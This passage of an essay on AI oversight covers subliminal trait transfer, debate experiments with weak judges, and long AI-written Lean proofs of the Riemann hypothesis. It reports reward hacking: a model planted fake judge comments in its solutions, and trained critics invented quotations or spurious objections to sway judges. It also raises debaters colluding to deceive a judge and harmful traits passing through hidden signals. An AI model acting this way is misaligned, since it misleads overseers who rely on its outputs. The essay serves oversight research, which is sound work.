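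The people in this experiment could have solved the problems themselves with more time. The experiment therefore shows that training can make reasoning quicker to check, but not that people could check reasoning beyond their own ability. Nobody tested whether the readers became better at arithmetic, so it measured checking and not transfer. The training also requires known answers, which an overseer would not have for the problems that matter most.

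Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model might avoid the tax by solving a problem first and then writing a separate proof for the reader. Kim and Lee tried something similar, training one model, the solver, to find answers and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier while keeping the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in their version of the original game. They did not test the translations on people. They also point out that the model trained in the original game might have done better if it had been able to reason before writing its proof.

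The translator's explanation may have little to do with how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer. That may be enough for someone who only wants to check the answer, but a pupil who wants to learn the solver's method could study a clear solution and learn a different method.

### Traits that pass without an explanation

Models can also pick up traits from a teacher's output that no reader could find there. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often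 than it did before training. Broadly harmful behaviour can pass to the student in the same way. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*.

In their first account, in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this happened only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A little algebra shows why a common origin could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's starting weights plus a small change, Δ. For a given input, let g list how strongly the output responds to each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about g · Δ. If training reduces the square of that difference, the first step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of (g · Δ)g. Multiplying this by Δ shows how far the step points towards the teacher:

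(g · Δ)g · Δ = (g · Δ)² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so a small enough step does not move the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. The argument does not guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. It also applies only if g is the same for both models, which would not be true of an unrelated student.

Later work suggests that the effect depends less on a common origin than it first appeared to, and that it is also less robust. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that transfer between different models is weaker, and suggests that the student picks up a direction in the teacher's internal activity, similar to a concept vector. When researchers could not produce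 a trait by adding such a direction to a model, as with a fondness for raccoons, the trait did not transfer.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in the openly available models they tested, the effect depended on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training and in 50% afterwards, but in only 13% when the researchers removed the instructions it had seen in training. They could not examine how OpenAI trains its models, in which the effect had appeared most reliably.

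These experiments transmit preferences between models of similar ability, so they provide no evidence that a skill can pass from a stronger model to a weaker one in this way. Nature Asia notes that the traits tested so far are simple and that it is unclear how more complex ones might be transmitted. A person would presumably learn nothing about owls from reading the same lists of numbers.

A student model's success therefore doesn't reliably show what people could learn from the same material. When Schut and colleagues searched for AlphaZero's concepts, they kept only those that an earlier version of the same network could learn. That version might have improved by picking up signals that only a network closely related to the teacher can use. If so, they could have kept some concepts that no grandmaster could have learned from the examples.

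## Whether weak judges reach the right answer when stronger debaters argue

The theory of debate suggests that even a very weak judge could pick the right answer under ideal conditions, without learning what the debaters know. Since 2022 researchers have tested this with people and language models as judges. The results depend heavily on the kind of advantage the debaters have over the judge, which in the early experiments was mostly access to a text.

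### Judges who could not see the story

In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual arrangement. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge has not. Each debater defends one of two answers to a question about the story and can show the judge certified quotations from the story. A judge who guesses is right half the time. The comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

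Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of argument did not make people significantly more accurate on such questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran longer debates between people. Their judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

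The benefit shrank when judges could see everything the debaters saw. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave weak model judges problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

Hidden text makes such a difference because a debater can quote it to the judge. Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship back, and the hidden story mentions that he saw smoke on the shore. A debater who quotes that sentence gives the judge what it needs to answer, because the judge can read the sentence as well as the debater can. But the judge will be no better at answering questions about the next story. When a debater's advantage is better calculation or better concepts, there may be no sentence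 to quote. The experiments with hidden stories therefore show that debate can give a judge a decisive piece of missing information, but they are much weaker evidence that debate can make up for a difference in ability.

### When the judge sees everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters. A strong model, acting as proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model read all this and decided whether the solution was correct. Under consultancy, the weaker model heard only from the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule that transforms one grid into another.

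Accuracy would be a misleading score here, because a judge can get a respectable one by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and then averaged the two results. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who approves everything is 60.8% accurate. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

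The table shows how much debate added to this score. For a sample of correct verdicts, it also shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
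| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was without a critic. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and once it had spoken, the judge became much less likely to check the solution and tended to summarise the criticism instead. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is more accurate than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. This is plausible, but both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether each matters on its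 own.

A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit. When the researchers removed the later rounds of argument, judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Extra computation alone does not seem to explain the benefit, because on the programming tasks judges still did worse with two independent consultants than with a proposer and a critic.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, published by the same researchers in June 2026, added mathematics problems. Some of its results suggest that consultancy is a poor standard of comparison. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw the solution without any argument. Debate did better than consultancy here only because hearing a one-sided case lowered the judge's score. The three successes in the table are more solid, because in those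 cases debate also beat showing the judge the solution alone, by 15 to 19 points.

How the successful judges used the criticism is less clear. Each scored within three points of its critic, as it would have by simply adopting the critic's opinion. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without scrutiny, although they were told to solve the problem independently. The high rates of checking in the table do not rule this out, since they cover only correct verdicts.

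A commenter on the June post objected that this was hardly a debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from a better-informed second opinion, but not how the judge would do if one speaker had to defend a falsehood.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had one speaker in every debate defend the false side, on a subject where many judges had already made up their minds. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Participants gave an answer, questioned either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or a single copy over three rounds, and then answered again.

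Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Consultancy raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 56.0%. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could have been due to chance.

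In the consultancy sessions, when the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 74.7% of sessions if the consultant was right and 50.7% if the consultant was wrong. Consultants were more persuasive when they were right, which was not the case in the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, but they still talked judges out of a correct first answer about half the time.

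People's confidence was more accurate after debates than after consultancy, but still not accurate enough to be very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome (1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. People scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than that baseline, and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better.

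Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. Their 507 participants judged pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each version of the experiment, about half the participants held a correct general belief about their topic and about half held a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. Unlike Rahman's participants, each person judged only one item, so practice and fatigue from earlier debates could not affect their judgments.

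Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p = .028). Among those who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate probably helped less than its 16-point gain suggests. People chose between two statements, so guessing at random would have raised the debate group's accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. The consultancy group started above 50%, so guessing could not have raised its score. Final accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

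Other results from the study make a real benefit more likely. When Carro and colleagues included people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3% were right, and those who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. Combining several readers' votes, with more weight for confident readers, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

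Debate had mixed effects on model judges. Among judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, too large a drop to be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that could have been chance. Most of these judges already knew many of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be confused by it. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8%, whereas consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. In this case, hearing both sides gave the judge more support for its mistake, although instructing a model to believe something only crudely imitates a real belief.

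In panels of three copies of the same model, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right (25.8% of the time) than when they were wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were wrong, though with three judges this contrast could be chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debaters and judge is intermediate, so that the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still assess their arguments. But their human judges also benefited from debate, even though the gap was presumably largest for them. The study did not vary the gap directly, and people and models differ in much more than ability.

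### Wider gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested many models as both judges and debaters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for judging and debating, using questions about common misconceptions. Stronger models were better judges but no better at winning debates. On another set of questions, neither skill improved much with general ability.

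If that pattern holds, a wide gap between debaters and judge does harm mainly because the judge is weak, and strengthening the debaters adds little harm. That is encouraging for debate, but in a different game, where one model hid malicious behaviour in a program and another looked for it, general ability helped the attacker much more than it helped the inspector.

Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

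P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed, so the best number depends on how fast the two skills improve. For a total gap of 400 rating points, where the stronger model would be expected to score 0.91 per game, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% with debate and between 9% and 14% with the other three games. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

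Debate did best by a wide margin, but a judge choosing between two answers would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The model also extrapolates linear trends beyond the systems that Engels and colleagues tested. It assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Debaters trained to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters were not trained to debate. A model trained on a judge's verdicts has many chances to learn which arguments mislead the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported an early success on questions about stories the judge could not see, but they assigned each debater an answer to defend.

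In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answer. A Gemini model, as Alice, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the same model, as Bob, criticised the solutions. A smaller Gemini model voted eight times on whether Alice was right. The votes set the rewards, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

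Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. She inserted comments written as if by the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse.

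Her best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The judge could solve only about 67% of such problems itself, so it helped a stronger model improve beyond the judge's own level. The judge did not improve, because the researchers kept its weights fixed.

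The success depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. In early trials with no word limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words, and they think debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default without some such restriction. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

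They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and accuse her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply largely restored her accuracy, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Elasky and colleagues found that later rounds added nothing in their experiments, but their judges did not face critics trained to mislead them.

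A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer, who played Alice's role, became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts got worse. An accurate proposer is useful, but this kind of training would be bad for an overseer who has to rely on the verdicts.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by sampling many solutions and keeping those the judge rated highest. On ten programming questions, this made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed the problem, and selecting the most effective criticisms as well made no clear difference. Having an objection at all seems to have mattered more than having the most effective one, at least under this fairly mild selection pressure.

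The most relevant experiment for teaching is a small one at the end of Kenton's study. The researchers rewarded Bob for moving the judge toward the correct answer, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when that was his only task, but convincing the judge was much harder, and he improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to a judge that was hard to sway or to noisy feedback. In either case, a model that could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones still had trouble convincing a weaker model.

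### Chess with dishonest advisers

*Deception Chess* describes a harsher test, an informal game organised on the forum LessWrong in which a weak player had to act on advice from three stronger ones. One adviser was honest and two secretly wanted the player to lose. The player's strength was equivalent to a rating of roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers were at about 1,500 to 1,600. The opponent was a chess program that the organiser put at 1,200 to 1,300. Without advice, the player would expect to score about 9 points in 100 games against it.

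The player won. When asked who had been honest, the player named one of the liars, with 70% confidence. The honest adviser once recommended a queen move that was a mistake. The liar thought the move was good but argued against it by making up a threat to trap the queen. An engine later showed that the threat was real. Near the end, the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, and the player refused because it looked like a trick.

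The player judged the moves and paid little attention to who proposed them. The advisers suggested many moves that the player could recognise as good but would never have considered, much as the beginner in the pawn ending could check the king move but not find it. This may have worked only because the gap in skill was modest. The program also blundered, and the game was effectively over before the liar who had won the player's trust found a chance to use it.

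In a second game, a newcomer to chess received advice from players rated about 1,900 and lost. Short of time, the newcomer captured a rook on a liar's advice, though the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. Because the newcomer was so inexperienced, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead and had to argue from general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as anyone. Afterwards the newcomer was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture had been lying. The player in the first game had trusted the wrong person and still won, though two games prove very little.

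### What a correct verdict shows

A judge can reach a correct verdict without understanding the answer. In the story experiments, one quotation may be enough to decide the question. In the programming tasks, a judge who copied a critic that was right 85% of the time would be equally accurate. Another judge might follow the argument, find the faulty line in the program and see why it fails. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these judges, but replacing the critic with one that is often wrong would help to do so. The judge who copies would then be wrong as often as the critic, while the judge who follows the argument should lose much less accuracy.

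Another part of the study by Carro and colleagues comes closest to testing a separate question, whether the judge has learned anything. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, they might read a debate about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research. They would then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

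Before the debate, 45 of 89 people (50.6%) chose correctly on the original question. Afterwards, 52 (58.4%) chose correctly on the related one. The reported p-value is 1.0 after correction for the study's many comparisons. Even without that correction, 89 people who guessed would get 52 or more right about 7% of the time. The result is consistent with people learning a useful amount or nothing.

Carro and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that people did about as well on the related question as others did on the question that was debated. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The two groups also started at different levels, so similar final scores do not imply similar gains.

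Even a clear success would have been a modest transfer of knowledge. Anyone who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners carried passengers in the 1970s can work out that an accident in 2000 may well have involved one. The reader would have learned a fact that supports several conclusions, which is more than a quotation about one story offers, but would be no better at assessing claims about fusion or mirror life.

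A proper test of judges' ability would have them assess new problems alone after a series of debates, and compare them with a group that had only practised. Rahman's participants each judged about nine debates and always gave a first answer before the arguments began, so their records would allow a rough version of this test. If their first answers became more accurate over successive debates, they might have learned from the debates how to assess such claims, though practice alone could have had the same effect.

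## Machine proofs that mathematicians have yet to understand

The judge of a debate can never be quite sure that the right side won, but a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct. In 2026, AI systems produced several proofs that are certainly correct but that hardly anyone understands. Because their correctness is settled, it is easier to see how much of the reasoning people have understood.

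### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean, which appeared in 2013, has attracted more mathematicians than any other such language, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A mathematician or an AI writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few axioms. If the kernel accepts the code, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug.

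Somebody still has to check that the code proves the right theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions suggested by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a person who knows the subject, but that person only has to read the statement.

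For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is very short. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Apart from a technical exclusion at s = 1, Lean's version amounts to this:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

A graduate student can confirm that this is the Riemann hypothesis without looking at the proof.

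### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this statement and of its extension to a family of related functions. He had found the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the code compiled, that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that independently written kernels accepted it, one of them in three and a quarter minutes on 64 parallel threads. According to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release.

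Alpöge published no paper with the code, saying that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke and that he had been padding the draft for fun. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. The draft's first theorem began with the statement that a number other than one half must be either larger or smaller than one half.

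Someone who read 20 pages every working day, 250 days a year, would need

60,000 / 20 = 3,000 working days, or 12 years

Twenty pages a day is fast for difficult mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's description of Claude's translation of the theorem's proof into Lean. Reading it at that pace would take about a week, but specialists spent months on it. At two pages a day, the Riemann draft would take 120 years to read. A hundred people reading 20 pages a day could split the draft and finish in six weeks, but each would have read only a hundredth of it.

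Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the Lean files contain the whole argument. There is simply too much of it to read.

Mathematicians could benefit from knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding the proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that they had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these no longer depend on an assumption. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and hoped to learn more from a proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

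### What people have extracted so far

They do know roughly how the argument goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into 14 components and finds one hard estimate, followed by two steps of a well-understood kind. The estimate concerns sums over the primes, of which the simplest is

G(x) = Σ Λ(n)(x/n − 1) − x log x + (1 + γ)x

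Here n runs over the whole numbers up to x. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The sum depends on where the primes fall, and the other terms cancel its average growth. When x is one million, the sum is about 12 million, and so is the total of the terms that cancel it. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the two differ by no more than about 48.

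The proof shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below a bound only slightly larger than √x, over long stretches of the number line. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, the sum would sometimes reach about x^0.6, ignoring a constant factor. When x is 10^1000, x^0.6 is 10^600, while a bound of x^0.55 is only 10^550, so the sum would eventually exceed the bound. Therefore no zero can have a real part greater than 1/2. Apart from the known exceptions, the zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is 1/2, so none of them can have a real part less than 1/2 either.

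This explains why a ceiling would be enough, but not why one exists. The proof that it exists uses, among many other things, a chain of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. When x is one million, the chain has about 1,000 lifts.

Alpöge has some idea of what the chain is for. He traces the argument back to one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To limit the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and repeatedly so, in the way that (x − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repetitions. If it is zero *m* times over at each of *N* solutions, then

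m × N ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

If a polynomial has degree 100 and each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. Mathematicians usually detect a repeated zero by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. In the new proof, each lift in the chain apparently serves the same purpose as one more repetition of the zero.

This is a recognisable idea with a history and a purpose, and it can be explained in a paragraph. But Alpöge concedes that he has little mastery of the theory behind the lifts, and that he is partly paraphrasing Claude's summary where Claude was the expert. He might not yet pass Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit, which allows no AI help.

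Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has started filling in the details with a 265-page working guide, written with the help of several AI models in the style of traditional number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality but reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean proof is complete, so the gaps are only in the readable account. Many mathematicians want to understand the proof, and on 1 December hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

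The proof has also become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein puts its readable edition at about 300,000 lines, less than 2% of the original, and a compact edition at 76,000. At 40 lines to a page, the readable edition would fill 7,500 pages, or 375 days of reading at 20 pages a day. According to the argument from incompressibility, some things have no short description, but a long first draft is evidently poor evidence that a proof is one of them.

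Lean's guarantee does not extend to readable accounts of a proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released that result with both a written proof and a Lean proof, but the two did not correspond. A guide to the Riemann proof could likewise be clear and convincing but describe a different argument from the one the kernels accepted, or one that does not work. Translating the guide into Lean step by step would be a good way to check for both problems.

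### Proofs that people absorbed more easily

Mathematicians understood some of the year's other AI results better. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among a large number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. (Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side.) The model's disproof was a construction that exceeds the limit. According to *A Discovery by Accident?*, it used only existing techniques, combined in a new way. The mathematicians who verified it could also say which related ideas were only background, which is a good sign that they understood it.

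In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they might lie. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it connected existing ones in ways nobody had noticed. Experts had made sense of it within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They were unusually well prepared, since they included Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who had pioneered some of the techniques the proof relied on.

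Familiar tools clearly help, but the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis seems to use them too. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, finds that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Specialists know each part, but perhaps nobody knows every part well. A pupil who lacks three of the ten ideas in a lesson will struggle even if others find all ten routine.

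A short answer does not guarantee understanding either. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a set of polynomial formulas moves points around, and a certain quantity calculated from the formulas is a nonzero constant, then other polynomials can always undo the move. A counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so anyone can check it by calculating the constant and substituting the two points. The calculation shows that the conjecture is false, but it does not by itself explain why, or how anyone might have thought of those formulas.

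Three results that Alpöge helped to announce on the same day show most clearly the effect of time spent on explanation. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks them by how "digested" they are. The most digested is a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in a finite time. It has a readable paper and a Lean version. The second is a proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its paper still needs proper writing, but it follows a clear strategy that experts expected, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies close to it. The least digested is the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean.

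Alpöge worked on the fluid equations with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and progress was slow for most of a year. The first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent was the most horrendous Buckmaster had ever read, but the collaboration later produced a readable paper. The Riemann proof, by contrast, came together late on a Sunday, and Alpöge released it that Friday. The three results also differ in length and subject, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra time mattered.

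Some of the difficulty may come from how AI systems write proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that human and AI proofs cite. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled human ones. They tended to build from basic tools where a person would cite a more advanced theorem, and human and AI proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. A proof built from basic tools can be correct but tiring to follow, like a chess lesson that works through every king move without mentioning the rule of the three squares. An editor who knows the advanced theorems can often substitute them, so this part of the difficulty should be fixable.

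### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Some philosophers think "proof" is the wrong word for the Lean files. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians can check these proofs because they understand them. A proof also lets people check for themselves, at least in principle, that a theorem is true.

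Lean meets this last requirement better than it may seem to, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, using a kernel written by people who had nothing to do with the proof. Mathematicians often rely on much weaker checks. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and De Toffoli and Duede themselves accept that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields.

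Their definition also implies that if someone explains Alpöge's argument well next year, it will turn from a non-proof into a proof, even though its logic will not have changed. It seems simpler to say that the Riemann hypothesis is proved and that, as hardly anyone disputes, people have not yet got what they wanted from the proof.

A proof that people can understand is not necessarily correct either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

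In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a public lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao argues that a proof contributes little to its field until people have digested it. They have to explain, referee and publish it. Eventually they also have to find the result's "right proof rather than its first proof", state the result in its natural generality and connect it with related results. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the slowest, and the one that AI can do least to speed up.

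In 1799 Paolo Ruffini wrote a nearly complete proof, some 500 pages long, that no general formula of the familiar kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof. Claude and the Anthropic team cut the Riemann proof by a factor of more than 50 in five days, which suggests that AI can do some of the work of tidying up proofs. But the result was still 300,000 lines long, and shortening a program doesn't necessarily make it a better explanation.

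Tao also thinks authors can help by describing their insights and false starts. This gives the Riemann proof an advantage over many AI results, because Alpöge guided the work and can answer questions about it. Most of the results OpenAI released in October, by contrast, came from a single prompt, according to Torres.

Whether anybody does this work depends partly on what the profession rewards. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread view among mathematicians that the real aim was always human understanding, and that proofs were a stand-in for it. This worked as long as nobody could produce a proof without understanding it. Sanderson wants universities to give credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have for solving an open problem. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that language models will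 take over some of the routine work. A model could justify steps that papers now leave to the reader, in a form that people can read and a computer can check, which would leave human authors more time for the main ideas.

### Unexplained or inexplicable

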